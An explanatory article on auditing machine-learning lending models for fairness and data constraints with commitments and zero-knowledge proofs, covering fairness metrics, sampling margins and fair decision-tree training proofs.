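# Auditing machine-learning models for fairness and data constraints without revealing the model

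## Why a model is audited without being shown, and the cryptography this needs

In a confidential model audit, the owner of a machine-learning model proves to an outside party that the model meets an agreed requirement, while keeping the model and its data secret. Researchers have developed cryptographic methods for this since about 2015, mainly for models that make decisions about people.

In a typical case, a lender trains a model on the repayment records of its past customers and uses it to accept or refuse new loan applications. The lender must show that it treats two groups of applicants alike, say women and men, which it and a regulator have agreed means that their approval rates differ by at most five percentage points. It will not hand over the model, because competitors would learn how it judges risk and applicants would learn which answers get a loan approved. It will not hand over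 its customers' records either.

The lender is the *provider* (cryptographers say "prover"), the party that owns the model and must prove something about it. The *auditor*, or "verifier", checks the proof. Here the auditor is a regulator, but in other cases it might be a hired firm or a customer. The *constraint* is the property the two have agreed the model must have.

The provider wants to pass the audit and reveal nothing else. The auditor wants a result that a dishonest provider could not have faked, because a provider may care more about accuracy than fairness and the two can conflict, as Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*. The applicants want to know that the model that passed is the one deciding on their loans, and they would prefer that the checks not expose their finances. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of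 Online Fairness* (2024) describes an auditing system for models already in service that addresses all three parties' concerns. The system keeps the provider's model and training data confidential, along with the applicants' queries, and a provider whose model is within the fairness limit can always convince an honest auditor.

### Why the plain options disappoint

If the lender tested its own model and published the figures, the regulator would have to trust that the figures were correct and that they described the model in use. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) remark in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that it is not uncommon for organisations to claim to run one program while outsiders suspect them of running another.

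A regulator who does not want to rely on the lender's word can send applications to the model and count the approvals. The result depends heavily on which applications are sent, as Shamsabadi, Wyllie and colleagues (2023) stress in *Confidential-PROFITT*, a method for proving that a model's training was fair. Suppose the model approves 60 per cent of women and 60 per cent of men, and the regulator tests it on 100 of each. Chance alone then produces a measured gap of more than five percentage points in over four audits out of ten. A larger sample reduces this error but does not correct for unrepresentative applicants. The Alan Turing Institute's *Pioneering new approaches to verifying the fairness of AI models* gives this second problem as a reason to examine training instead.

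Yadav, Roy-Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *FairProof*, use the example of a bank to raise two further problems with auditing a model through queries. Whoever asks enough questions can work out a good deal about the model, so it doesn't stay secret. Nothing stops the bank, either, from using one model to answer the auditor and another to answer its customers. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that queries alone are in any case not enough for a rigorous audit.

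An auditor with full access to the lender's code, training data and model weights (the numbers set by training) could settle most of this by rerunning whatever seems doubtful. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016), a law-review article by computer scientists and legal scholars, uses credit to illustrate the problems with such access. A lender looks at detailed financial information about each applicant, which the law may forbid it to disclose, and its scoring method may be a legitimate trade secret. Disclosing only the code would protect customers' information, but the auditor would learn little from it, because in machine learning the code contains the training method and not the decision rule learned from the data. The article also points out that however much a company publishes about its rule, a refused applicant can still wonder whether the company applied that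 rule to her.

One compromise is to have a third party, bound to secrecy, inspect everything and report only the verdict. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, consider this rarely practical. The auditor needs deep expertise in model training and security good enough to protect another company's trade secrets, which makes it expensive, and there is often no auditor that both sides trust.

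Cryptographers replace the third party with a commitment, which fixes the model in place, and a zero-knowledge proof, which then establishes a fact about it.

### Commitments

A commitment is a short string that binds its creator to a secret file without revealing the file. It is often compared to a letter in a sealed envelope left on a table, which nobody can read and the writer can no longer change.

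A commitment scheme is an algorithm that takes a message *m* and a random string *ρ* and returns com = Commit(*m*; *ρ*). The provider publishes com and keeps *m* and *ρ*. To open the commitment, the provider reveals both, and anyone can rerun the algorithm to check whether it returns com. Luck and colleagues require the scheme to be *hiding*, meaning that com leaks nothing about *m*, and *binding*, meaning that no feasible amount of computation lets the provider open one com to two different messages.

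In practice the provider can build a commitment from a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any size into a string of fixed length, 32 bytes in a common version. Nobody can find two files with the same hash. The random string is needed to hide the model. If a lender's whole model were a single credit-score cut-off between 300 and 850, and the lender published the hash of that number alone, the regulator could hash all 551 candidates and see which one matched. With a long random string mixed in, the regulator would also have to guess the string, which is infeasible.

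A commitment alone proves nothing about its contents. The lender could have committed to a grossly unfair model or a file of gibberish. One remedy is to open the commitment, but the lender refuses to reveal the model.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. A small game shows how this is possible.

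A colour-blind auditor holds two balls that look identical to her, and the provider claims that one is red and the other green. She puts both behind her back, swaps them or leaves them as they were, then shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. A provider who sees two colours answers correctly every time. If the balls were the same colour, the provider could only guess, and would be right half the time. Guessing correctly twenty times in a row happens only about one time in a million, so after twenty correct answers the auditor has good reason to believe the claim, though she still doesn't know which ball is red.

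The game has the three properties that cryptographers demand of such proofs:

- *Completeness*: if the statement is true and both sides follow the rules, the auditor accepts.
- *Soundness*: if the statement is false, the auditor accepts only with negligible probability, whatever tricks the provider tries.
- *Zero knowledge*: the exchange leaks nothing except the truth of the statement. The auditor knew all along whether she had swapped the balls, so she could have written out the whole list of questions and correct answers by herself. A conversation that she could have invented cannot have taught her anything about the colours.

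Model audits need a stricter form of soundness, called knowledge soundness, which requires that a provider who convinces the auditor actually possess the secret that makes the statement true. There are so many more possible files than 32-byte strings that some fair model almost certainly matches the string the lender published as its commitment, although nobody could ever find that model. A proof that such a model exists would therefore be useless to the regulator, who needs to know that the lender has it.

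In the lender's case, the public part of the statement consists of the commitment, the five-point limit and the *audit set*, the applications on which the parties test the model. The secret part, which cryptographers call the witness, is the model together with the random string. The parties have written the constraint as a *predicate*, a computation that returns yes or no. It runs the model on every application in the audit set, calculates the two approval rates and checks that their difference is within the limit. The lender gives a single proof that its secret model and random string open the published commitment and that the predicate returns yes for that same model. If the proof did not cover the commitment, the lender could run the test on a different model that meets the limit. An auditor who accepts the proof learns that the gap on the audit set is within five points, but not its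 exact size.

To prove a computation of this kind, the provider rewrites it as a long list of additions and multiplications of whole numbers modulo a large prime, and proves that each one is correct. This arithmetic has no decimals, so the provider first multiplies each number in the model by a fixed scale factor and rounds the result. With a factor of 1,000, a weight of 0.73158 becomes 732.

### Who can check a proof

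The game with the balls is an *interactive* proof, in which the two sides exchange messages, and it convinces only the auditor who takes part. A film of the game would not persuade anyone else, because the auditor and the provider could have agreed beforehand when she would swap the balls. The provider could then have given twenty correct answers even if both balls were red. If the lender proves its case to the regulator in this way, everyone else has to take the regulator's word for the outcome.

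A *non-interactive* proof is a file that the provider writes once and anyone can check afterwards. In the standard construction, which Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir found in 1986, the provider applies a hash function to everything it has written so far and uses the result in place of the auditor's next random question. The provider cannot predict the hash before fixing its messages, so it cannot tailor them to the question without trying an astronomical number of variants. This construction does not work for the coloured balls, where the auditor's choice has to stay hidden until the provider answers, but in many proof systems for models the auditor's random questions are public.

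This matters in a public dispute over lending because a refused applicant or a newspaper could check the lender's proof without anyone's permission. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues use proofs of this kind, which take about ten milliseconds to check on the image models they tested. *Non-Interactive and Publicly Verifiable Zero-Knowledge Proof for Fair Decision Trees* applies the idea to a company that wants to demonstrate fairness to regulators or customers but is reluctant to disclose its model.

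Non-interactive proofs are often also very short, and the short ones are called SNARKs. Allen and colleagues complain that people in the cryptocurrency business call any compact proof of correct computation "zero-knowledge", whether or not it hides its inputs. A lender that buys such a system should therefore ask whether its proofs hide their inputs.

### From accountable algorithms to fair decision trees

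Zero-knowledge proofs date from the 1980s. The proposal to use them for overseeing automated decisions came from Joshua Kroll, whose doctoral work at Princeton dates from 2015. In the talk *Accountable Algorithms*, which shares its title with a later article, Kroll observed that computer scientists like to start from an exact specification of what a program should do. Legislators often cannot supply one because precision would be politically and practically unworkable, so they leave laws ambiguous and courts resolve the disputes afterwards. Kroll therefore used commitments and zero-knowledge proofs to build a protocol in which automated decisions leave evidence that a court or an agency could use later, while all or part of the decision rule could stay secret.

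In the 2016 article's scheme, a decision-maker publishes a commitment to its rule, another to the inputs in a particular case and a third to the decision it reached. It then proves in zero knowledge that the committed rule, applied to the committed inputs, gives the committed decision. If an applicant sues, the court can order the lender to open all three commitments. Kroll and colleagues called the resulting property *procedural regularity*, meaning that the decision-maker applied an announced set of rules consistently in each case. They noted that this property does not make the rules good. A lender that consistently applies a rule of refusing every woman would still satisfy it. They also described extensions to some questions of substance, such as showing that a credit rule is blind to race. A gap in approval rates is harder to address because it shows up only across many decisions.

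Other work addressed parts of the problem. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* proposes public audits of confidential government records under rules that are also confidential. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues applied zero-knowledge proofs to machine learning. Their proofs show that a secret decision tree (a model that sorts each case through a series of simple questions) made a given prediction or reached a given accuracy on a set of test cases. *PrivFair* (2022), a software library, addressed fairness, but used secure multiparty computation, in which the parties calculate a result together without showing each other their inputs. In 2023, Shamsabadi and colleagues applied zero-knowledge proofs to fairness, with proofs for decision trees that cover the training run as well as the finished model.

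A year later, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues cited Kroll and the Shamsabadi group as the earlier work on auditing by zero-knowledge proof, and noted that none of it handled deep neural networks. The wider literature on zero-knowledge proofs for machine learning was growing fast by then. In *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network*, Xing, Zhang and colleagues (2023) count more than 50 such schemes, most of them for purposes other than fairness.

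### The steps of an audit

A complete audit no longer takes long for models of the kind that lenders use. Masserova, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *AudiFair*, tested theirs on a model made of 100 small decision trees, with 10,000 audit examples of 10 features each. The provider needed 42 seconds to produce the proof and the auditor 2 seconds to check it. Designs differ in detail, and some prove facts about the training run and need no audit set. For a test of a finished model, the order that Luck and colleagues recommend, followed by the proofs that protect individual applicants, comes to this:

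1. The lender and the regulator agree on the constraint and write it as a predicate, including the limit of five percentage points.
2. The lender finishes training its model and sends the regulator a commitment to it. If the constraint also concerns the training data, the lender commits to those as well.
3. Only now does the regulator draw the audit set and send it over. These are *fresh data*, examples drawn independently of the model and its training data once the model is fixed. A lender that saw them earlier could shape the model to suit them.
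4. The lender runs the predicate on the committed model and the audit set, and gives the regulator a zero-knowledge proof that the answer is yes.
5. The regulator checks the proof. If it holds, the regulator certifies the commitment, for instance by signing and publishing it.
6. When the lender later decides on an application, it sends the applicant the decision together with a *proof of inference*, a zero-knowledge proof that the model behind the certified commitment computed this decision from this application.

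## Writing a constraint as a statement that can be checked

A lender and a regulator might agree that approval rates for women and men may differ by at most five percentage points. To write this limit as a predicate, they must also specify which applicants count, who records each applicant's sex, and whether the limit applies to the applicants in the test or to everyone who might apply.

Luck and colleagues write the predicates of many audit systems in one form, *f*(*h*, *D*, *S*), where *h* is the model, *D* is the training data and *S* is the audit set. The function *f* returns 1 if the constraint holds and 0 otherwise. Most constraints need only some of the three inputs. For example, a test of a finished model does not use *D*, and a ban on certain training records does not use *S*.

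### Accuracy and differences between groups

To measure accuracy, the parties need an audit set in which each entry pairs an applicant's details *x* with the true outcome *y*, for instance 1 for a borrower who repaid and 0 for one who defaulted. If *S* has *n* entries, the error rate is

error(*h*, *S*) = (number of entries where *h*(*x*) ≠ *y*) / *n*

and the predicate returns 1 when this is at most an agreed limit *t*. An average of this kind can hide who suffers from the errors. If women make up 5 per cent of the audit set, a model that is wrong about every woman and right about every man has an error rate of only 5 per cent.

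The demographic parity gap compares the groups directly. Let *n*₀ and *n*₁ be the numbers of women and men in *S*, and *a*₀ and *a*₁ the numbers of each that the model approves. Then

gap(*h*, *S*) = |*a*₀/*n*₀ − *a*₁/*n*₁|

and the predicate returns 1 when the gap is at most *t*. Division is awkward in the whole-number arithmetic of a proof. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, give a form that avoids it, which here becomes |*a*₀*n*₁ − *a*₁*n*₀| ≤ *t* × *n*₀*n*₁. Suppose the lender's model approves 3,000 of 5,000 men and 2,750 of 5,000 women. Both sides then equal 1,250,000, so the model sits exactly on the five-point limit and passes.

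Even this simple sum can go wrong inside a proof system. In *ZK-SR117*, Uddin, Orpita and colleagues (2026) proved the parity gap of a model trained on US mortgage applications from 2022. In their first design, the running total exceeded the range they had set for the arithmetic, and at 8,192 applications the results were off by 98 per cent on average. They fixed this by proving the counts in batches of 1,024 and adding up the batches afterwards.

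The parties must also choose whether to compare rates by their difference or their ratio. Approval rates of 60 and 55 per cent differ by five points, and so do rates of 6 and 1 per cent, although in the second case men are six times as likely to get a loan. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives a ratio of 0.92 for the first pair and 0.17 for the second. *Ethical Adversaries* (2020) describes this measure and cites the "80% rule" that US employment regulators apply to it. Couteau and colleagues treat the choice between the two measures as normative and leave it open in their framework.

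Neither version accounts for who would repay. A lender could pick its male customers carefully, approve women at random, and still meet the limit. *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models* (2019) quotes this objection from Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro, who called demographic parity "seriously flawed". Women approved this way would default more often, which would hurt them and might later serve as evidence against lending to women.

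Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equalized odds instead, which compares people who have the same outcome:

Pr(*h*(*x*) = 1 | woman, *y*) = Pr(*h*(*x*) = 1 | man, *y*), for *y* = 0 and for *y* = 1

Women and men must have the same chance of approval among applicants who would repay, and also among those who would default. An audit predicate computes the four approval rates and checks that the difference between women and men in each group is at most *t*. A model that predicts repayment perfectly always passes.

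Equalized odds is hard to audit because it depends on the outcome *y*. A lender never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so its records contain outcomes only for people whom an earlier model or a loan officer approved. Those outcomes may also reflect past unfairness. For example, if women paid higher interest and defaulted more often as a result, an equalized-odds check would still count those defaults as correct labels. Demographic parity doesn't use outcomes, which makes it much easier to audit.

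### Similar people, similar decisions

Group measures permit a good deal of arbitrary treatment, because a model can refuse one woman and approve another with the same finances as long as the totals come out right. Dwork and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed a rule about individuals. It assumes a distance *d*(*x*, *x*′) between 0 and 1 that measures how much two applicants differ in respects relevant to the loan. If *M*(*x*) is the model's probability of approving *x*, the rule requires

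|*M*(*x*) − *M*(*x*′)| ≤ *d*(*x*, *x*′) for every pair of applicants

so two people at distance 0.1 may have chances of approval that differ by at most ten percentage points. For models that answer only yes or no, Yadav and colleagues use a local version: the model is *ε*-fair for an applicant *x*\* if it gives the same decision to everyone within distance *ε* of *x*\*. Their distance ignores sensitive features such as race and sex and counts the others equally, though they say that a domain expert could supply a different one.

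An auditor cannot check this condition by running the model on a list of applicants, because it also covers people who are not on any list. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) notes that no sample-based method can guarantee the condition for all pairs of people. The provider instead has to prove a property of the model's structure around each applicant.

Choosing the distance involves most of the moral judgments in the rule. Leaving out race does little if the model can use postcodes, which can correlate highly with ethnicity (*Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning*, 2024). Two applicants who differ only in postcode may then count as far apart. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) adds that the rule compares only people who are already similar, and that policy-makers must define similarity, which will not be simple. If men earn more than women on average and the distance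 includes income, a model can satisfy the rule and still approve far more men. Dwork and colleagues showed that the rule yields equal approval rates only under certain conditions on the distance between the two groups.

A model that refuses everybody meets all of these fairness constraints perfectly. The parties therefore usually want an accuracy requirement as well.

### Constraints on data and training

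A data constraint takes a simpler form. If *L* is a list of records that the provider must not use, such as customers who withdrew their consent, the predicate is

*f*(*D*) = 1 if no record in *D* is also in *L*

and for a model that the provider must train by a stated procedure *T* it is

*f*(*h*, *D*) = 1 if *h* = *T*(*D*)

Many training procedures use random numbers, for instance to shuffle the records. Luck and colleagues treat those numbers as part of *D*, so that the procedure always gives the same model for the same input.

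The first predicate is a statement about a file, so a lender could satisfy it with a clean file it never used for training. Joining it to the second predicate with "and" makes it a statement about the model. The combined statement still catches only exact matches, so a record with one digit changed goes undetected unless the parties define a looser kind of match. Neither predicate shows where the records came from or whether they describe real people.

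### From the audit set to the population

A data constraint concerns a fixed file, so proving the predicate shows that the constraint holds. For accuracy and fairness, the regulator cares about all the lender's applicants, but the predicate covers only those in the audit set *S*. Luck and colleagues write *F* for the property of the population and *f* for the same property of *S*. Cryptography establishes *f* with a negligible chance of error. Inferring *F* from *f* relies on ordinary statistics and has a much larger error.

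Suppose the auditor draws *n* people independently from a population in which a share *p* would get approval, and the share in the sample is *q*. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often the two are far apart:

Pr(|*q* − *p*| ≥ *δ*) ≤ 2e^(−2*nδ*²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to *α* and solving for the margin gives *δ* = √(ln(2/*α*) / (2*n*)), which keeps the probability of being wrong at or below *α*. Halving the margin takes four times as many people. The inequality holds for any *p* and any *n*, but it assumes that the provider fixed the model before the auditor drew the sample. Black, Gillis and Hall (2024) warn that firms could otherwise pick models that look fair on one dataset but are not fair across the people they serve.

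For accuracy, Luck and colleagues let a model pass if its measured error is at most *t* + *δ*, where *t* is the agreed limit and *δ* is an allowance for sampling error. A model whose true error is within *t* then fails only if the sample overstates its error by more than *δ*. A model whose true error exceeds *t* + 2*δ* passes only if the sample understates it by at least *δ*. Each mistake has a probability of at most 2e^(−2*nδ*²), where *n* is the number of samples. This is about 0.0007 for 10,000 samples with *δ* = 0.02, or for 40,000 samples with *δ* = 0.01. If the agreed limit is 5 per cent, a pass on 10,000 samples with *δ* = 0.02 shows that the true error is at most 9 per cent.

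A gap between two groups depends on two uncertain rates, and their margins of error add up in the worst case, when one rate is too high and the other too low. For 99.9 per cent confidence in the lender's case, each group gets half of the permitted failure probability, or 0.0005. With 5,000 applicants per group, *δ* = √(ln 4,000 / 10,000), which is about 0.029. The measured rates are 60 and 55 per cent, a gap of 0.05, but the audit shows only that the population gap is below about 0.11, which is more than twice the limit.

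The result is worse when one group is small. Suppose the auditor again draws 10,000 applicants, of whom 500 are women and 9,500 are men, and finds the same approval rates. The margin is now about 0.091 for women and 0.021 for men, so the population gap could be as large as 0.16. Adding more men would hardly reduce it. Couteau and colleagues observe that rare groups increase the number of samples an audit needs unless the auditor can sample from them directly, in this case by deliberately drawing 5,000 women. Equalized odds divides the groups further, by whether applicants would default. If a fifth of the 5,000 applicants in each group would default, the auditor has only 1,000 defaulters per group to compare. With four rates sharing the same overall confidence, the margin for each group's approval rate among defaulters is about 0.067.

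Hoeffding's inequality is conservative because it holds for every possible approval rate. The usual normal approximation puts the lender's population gap below about 0.08 instead of 0.11. Uddin and colleagues proved a gap of 0.0624 on a sample of 32,768 real applications, 6,166 from nonwhite and 26,602 from white applicants. The gap on all 102,477 held-out applications was 0.0653, a difference of about 0.003, while Hoeffding's margins for groups of those sizes add up to 0.038. An auditor facing a provider that might cheat may still prefer the wider margin, because it does not depend on an approximation.

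A margin of this kind does not account for errors from drawing the audit set from the wrong population. If 1 per cent of the records are unrepresentative and all of them fall in a group that makes up 5 per cent of applicants, then 20 per cent of that group's records are unrepresentative, and its approval rate could be off by twenty points. The parties therefore have to specify the population, such as last year's applicants or everyone eligible for a loan, before they can say what counts as a sample of it.

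They also have to agree on how to clean the data. When Uddin and colleagues first ran their system, one batch did not finish, and they traced the failure to a single application with an implausible loan-to-value ratio, probably a placeholder code. They then capped extreme values by a published rule, and the gap on the held-out applications fell from 0.0911 to 0.0653. The researchers attribute the distortion in the model to that one record, although the rule changed other extreme values too. In either case, cleaning the data changed the gap by about half of a five-point limit, so the predicate should include the cleaning rule.

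### Who sets the limit

The limit of five percentage points has to come from outside the mathematics. A regulator may impose it, a law may suggest it, or a customer may write it into a contract. Gasser et al. (2026), in *AI's Measurement Trap*, point out that metrics are "always partial, contestable" and that people who know the metric will aim for it at the expense of its purpose. A provider that could choose the measure and limit after seeing the results would pick ones its model met. Couteau and colleagues therefore require the parties to fix such choices in advance and state them as part of the claim.

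When the sample is small, an audit must also risk either failing some compliant models or passing some non-compliant ones. Luck and colleagues favour the provider, so that a compliant model almost never fails. For the parity gap they accept a measured value of up to *t* + 2*δ*, which guarantees a population gap of at most *t* + 4*δ*. With 5,000 applicants per group and a five-point limit, a model could pass with a measured gap of nearly 0.11 and a true gap of 0.16. A regulator who wanted to be sure that the true gap was within five points would have to demand a measured gap of at most *t* − 2*δ*. No model could meet that demand with 5,000 applicants per group, because even a measured gap of zero would allow a true gap of 0.058. With about 41,500 applicants per group, *δ* falls to 0.01 and a measured gap of 0.03 would be enough.

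Uddin and colleagues' test also starts by assuming that the bank complies. It flags a model only if the measured gap exceeds the limit by more than chance plausibly explains, with a 5 per cent risk of flagging a model that is exactly on the limit. They simulated 5,000 audits for each combination of sample size and true gap, with a limit of 0.05 and a minority group of 18.8 per cent. The table gives the share of non-compliant models that the test flagged.

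| Applications in the audit set | True gap of 0.07 | True gap of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 12.8% | 34.4% |
| 8,192 | 41.1% | 97.3% |
| 32,768 | 88.7% | 100.0% |

A bank with an unfair model benefits from a small audit under this rule. Under the stricter rule, it would almost never pass, whatever the size of the audit, and a bank whose true gap is below the limit would benefit from a large audit. A regulator that lets the provider influence the size of the audit set should therefore prefer the stricter rule.

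In *Don't Trust the Process*, Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) object to turning questions of governance into computable claims. They argue that doing so depends on unexamined assumptions, which leave loopholes for dishonest companies and lead to misplaced trust. The choices above partly support their argument, since two parties can each say "a five-point limit" but mean different rules, one of which a model satisfies and the other it violates. Writing down the predicate at least lets anyone who reads it see the difference.

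### Who supplies the sensitive attribute

The parity predicate has to sort applicants into groups, but many lenders do not record race or even sex. In Luck and colleagues' protocol, the auditor supplies the audit set and can add a column for the attribute, which the predicate uses but the model never receives. The auditor must then find people willing to disclose the attribute, or use records that already contain it, as Uddin and colleagues did with the mortgage data.

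Another option is to infer the attribute, for example from names and addresses, but mistakes make a model look fairer than it is. Suppose the two groups are equally large and the inference puts one person in ten from each into the wrong group, regardless of the model's decision. A tenth of each inferred group then belongs to the other group, so the measured gap is 80 per cent of the real one. A true gap of 0.06 would appear as 0.048 and pass a limit of 0.05. If the provider supplies the attribute, it can deliberately mislabel people to the same effect. A zero-knowledge proof would not reveal this, because it shows only that the provider computed the gap correctly from the labels, whether or not they are true.

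### Several constraints at once

Constraints are easy to combine into a single predicate that returns 1 only if every part does. Luck and colleagues give the example of a model that must both stay under an error limit and result from the stated training procedure. Checking several constraints together also requires only a modestly larger sample. If ten constraints each concern a single rate and the parties want 99.9 per cent confidence in all of them together, each gets a tenth of the permitted failure probability. The sample size depends on that probability only through its logarithm, so one audit set can cover all ten constraints with about 30 per cent more people than one constraint would need. Couteau and colleagues rely on this to check many criteria on one public sample, provided the parties fix the criteria first.

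The greater danger is that no useful model can meet all the constraints. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) points out that demographic parity rules out a perfect model whenever outcomes correlate with group membership. For example, if 80 per cent of men and 60 per cent of women would repay a loan, a perfect model satisfies equalized odds but has a demographic parity gap of 0.20.

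Suppose the regulator demands equalized odds exactly and a parity gap of at most 0.05. Let the model approve a share *r* of those who would repay and a share *s* of those who would default, the same in both groups. Its approval rate is 0.8*r* + 0.2*s* for men and 0.6*r* + 0.4*s* for women, a gap of 0.2 × (*r* − *s*). To keep the gap within 0.05, *r* can exceed *s* by at most 25 percentage points. The most accurate model that meets both limits approves everyone who would repay and three-quarters of those who would default, and it is right 77.5 per cent of the time. If the regulator also requires 80 per cent accuracy, every lender fails, however honest it is, and the parties have to decide which of the three limits to relax.

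## Proving that a decision tree was trained fairly

In Confidential-PROFITT, which Shamsabadi and colleagues published in 2023, the lender trains a decision tree under limits on how far it can sort people by sex or race. Without needing an audit set, the lender then proves in zero knowledge that the finished tree stays within those limits on the lender's training records, which the regulator never sees.

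### How a tree grows

A decision tree sorts applicants using a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether an applicant's income is above a certain threshold. The answers lead to a final node, or leaf, that holds the decision. Training starts with the records of all past customers in a single node. The algorithm tries every feature with a range of thresholds, measures how well each question would separate customers who repaid from those who defaulted, and splits the node using the best question. It repeats this in each new node and stops at an agreed depth or when too few records remain. A leaf's decision is to approve if most of the past customers in it repaid.

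A common measure of separation is Gini impurity. If a share *p* of the customers in a node repaid, the node's impurity is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 0 if everyone repaid and 0.5 if half did. The gain of a split is the amount by which it lowers the impurity:

gain = impurity(node) − (*n*₁/*n*) × impurity(child 1) − (*n*₂/*n*) × impurity(child 2)

where *n* is the number of customers in the node and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers in its two children.

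For example, a node of 100 customers, of whom 60 repaid and 40 defaulted, has an impurity of 0.48. A split by income puts 60 people in one child, 50 of whom repaid, and 40 in the other, 10 of whom repaid. Its gain is 0.16. A split by years in the current job puts 50 people in each child, and 46 repaid in one and 14 in the other. Its gain is 0.20, so an ordinary algorithm chooses the second split.

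### Limiting what a split reveals

Shamsabadi and colleagues also measure the gain of each split on the sensitive attribute, and allow a split only if this gain is small. Suppose the 100 customers are 50 women and 50 men, so the impurity for sex is 0.5. The income split puts 30 women and 30 men in one child and 20 of each in the other. Both children are half women, so the gain on sex is 0. The job-tenure split puts 40 men and 10 women in one child, and 10 men and 40 women in the other. Each child has an impurity of 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, so the gain is 0.5 − 0.32 = 0.18. If the bound on this gain is 0.05, the algorithm rejects the job-tenure split and uses the income split.

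If the tree stopped there, the job-tenure version would classify 82 of the 100 customers correctly and approve 80 per cent of the men and 20 per cent of the women. The income version would classify 80 correctly and approve 60 per cent of each group. Here the bound lowers accuracy by two percentage points and removes a 60-point gap in approval rates. Accuracy falls further when the features that predict repayment are also the ones that differ most between the groups.

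The bound is adjustable. With two groups of equal size, no split can have a gain above 0.5, so a bound of 0.5 leaves ordinary training unchanged. A bound of 0 rules out every split that changes the balance of the groups at all, so the tree usually ends up as a single leaf that gives everyone the same answer. The algorithm needs each customer's sex to apply the bound, even if the tree never splits on it.

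Equalized odds requires comparing women and men with the same outcome. In the example, that means measuring the gain on sex separately among the 60 customers who repaid and the 40 who defaulted.

Methods for training fair decision trees predate attempts to prove their use. *Exploring the Design Space of Fair Tree Learning Algorithms* (2025) describes an early method that penalised splits that revealed too much about sensitive groups, then changed the decisions at some of the leaves. Another method looked for the most accurate split among those that met a fairness threshold. Compliance with a threshold is easier to prove, because the auditor can check that a number is below a limit without knowing which other splits the algorithm considered.

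### What the lender proves

As Luck and colleagues describe the scheme, the proof concerns the paths that the training records take through the tree. It has four steps:

1. The lender commits to the tree, meaning the question at each node and the decision at each leaf, and to the training records, including each customer's sex.
2. For each record, it proves which path the record takes. At every node on the path, it compares a secret number in the record with a secret threshold in the tree.
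3. It adds up how many women and how many men pass through each node.
4. It proves that the counts at every node satisfy the bound.

The fourth step can avoid division. Let *w*₁ and *m*₁ be the numbers of women and men in one child, and *w*₂ and *m*₂ the numbers in the other. The gain on sex works out as 2(*w*₁*m*₂ − *w*₂*m*₁)² / (*n*²*n*₁*n*₂), so it is enough to show that

2(*w*₁*m*₂ − *w*₂*m*₁)² ≤ bound × *n*²*n*₁*n*₂

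For the job-tenure split, the left side is 4,500,000. With a bound of 0.05, the right side is 1,250,000, so the lender cannot complete the proof.

This is a predicate *f*(*h*, *D*) about the tree and the training data. It is weaker than *h* = *T*(*D*), the claim that the lender followed a particular training procedure. The regulator doesn't learn whether the lender picked the best split at any node, and a hand-drawn tree would pass if its splits stayed within the bound.

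Leaving out the search for the best split saves most of the work. A proof system fixes its list of additions and multiplications in advance, and the list cannot depend on secret data. To rerun the training inside the proof, the lender would therefore have to score every possible split at every node while hiding which customers reached which node. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) names this hidden sorting of records as a main reason why rerunning the training of a tree model takes so much computation. Suppose the lender has 30,000 customers with 23 features each and tries 128 thresholds per feature. Growing a tree five levels deep in the most direct way takes about 440 million comparisons between a customer's data and a threshold. Checking the finished tree takes only five comparisons per customer, or 150,000 in total, plus a proof of the bound at each of the 31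 nodes.

### Tags and keys

Each of those comparisons still breaks down into many multiplications. Confidential-PROFITT handles them efficiently with vector oblivious linear evaluation (VOLE), which Melissaris and colleagues also use and explain in detail.

Before the proof, the two sides run a protocol that gives them matching random numbers. The auditor ends up with a secret key Δ, the same throughout, and a further secret number *K*(*x*) for each value *x* in the proof. The provider holds *x* and a tag *M*(*x*) such that

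*M*(*x*) = *K*(*x*) + *x*Δ

with all arithmetic modulo a large prime. The auditor doesn't learn *x*, because the provider sends only the difference between *x* and a random number.

The tag commits the provider to *x*. Suppose the prime is 101, Δ is 7 and *K*(*x*) is 20. A provider with the value 3 holds the tag 41. To claim later that the value was 4, it would have to produce the tag 48, which it cannot compute without knowing Δ. With a nineteen-digit prime, a guess will practically never succeed.

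Additions cost almost nothing, since each side simply adds up the numbers it already holds. For a multiplication, suppose the provider claims that *z* = *xy*. The auditor computes *K*(*x*)*K*(*y*) + *K*(*z*)Δ, which always equals

*M*(*x*)*M*(*y*) − (*xM*(*y*) + *yM*(*x*) − *M*(*z*))Δ + (*xy* − *z*)Δ²

If the claim is true, the last term disappears. The provider knows the other two coefficients and can send them in masked form for the auditor to check. If the claim is false, the provider has to find two numbers that fit a key it doesn't know. The two sides can test many multiplications at once by combining them with random weights.

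Xing and colleagues attribute VOLE's popularity in machine learning to its efficiency and its suitability for table lookups and for checking that a number lies in a given range. Its disadvantages for an audit are that the parties exchange more data for longer computations and that the proof convinces only the auditor who holds Δ. Anyone who knows Δ can calculate a valid tag for any value, so an outsider who reads the record of the exchange cannot rule out that the auditor gave Δ to the provider.

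### The experiments

Shamsabadi and colleagues tested the method on four datasets that are common in fairness research. COMPAS contains records of criminal defendants in Florida and whether they reoffended. Communities and Crime describes US communities and their crime rates. Default Credit covers credit-card customers in Taiwan and whether they missed a payment, and Adult is an extract from the US census used to predict income. A company could certify its tree in less than two minutes under either demographic parity or equalized odds. Limiting the gain of each split on the sensitive attribute made the final trees fairer.

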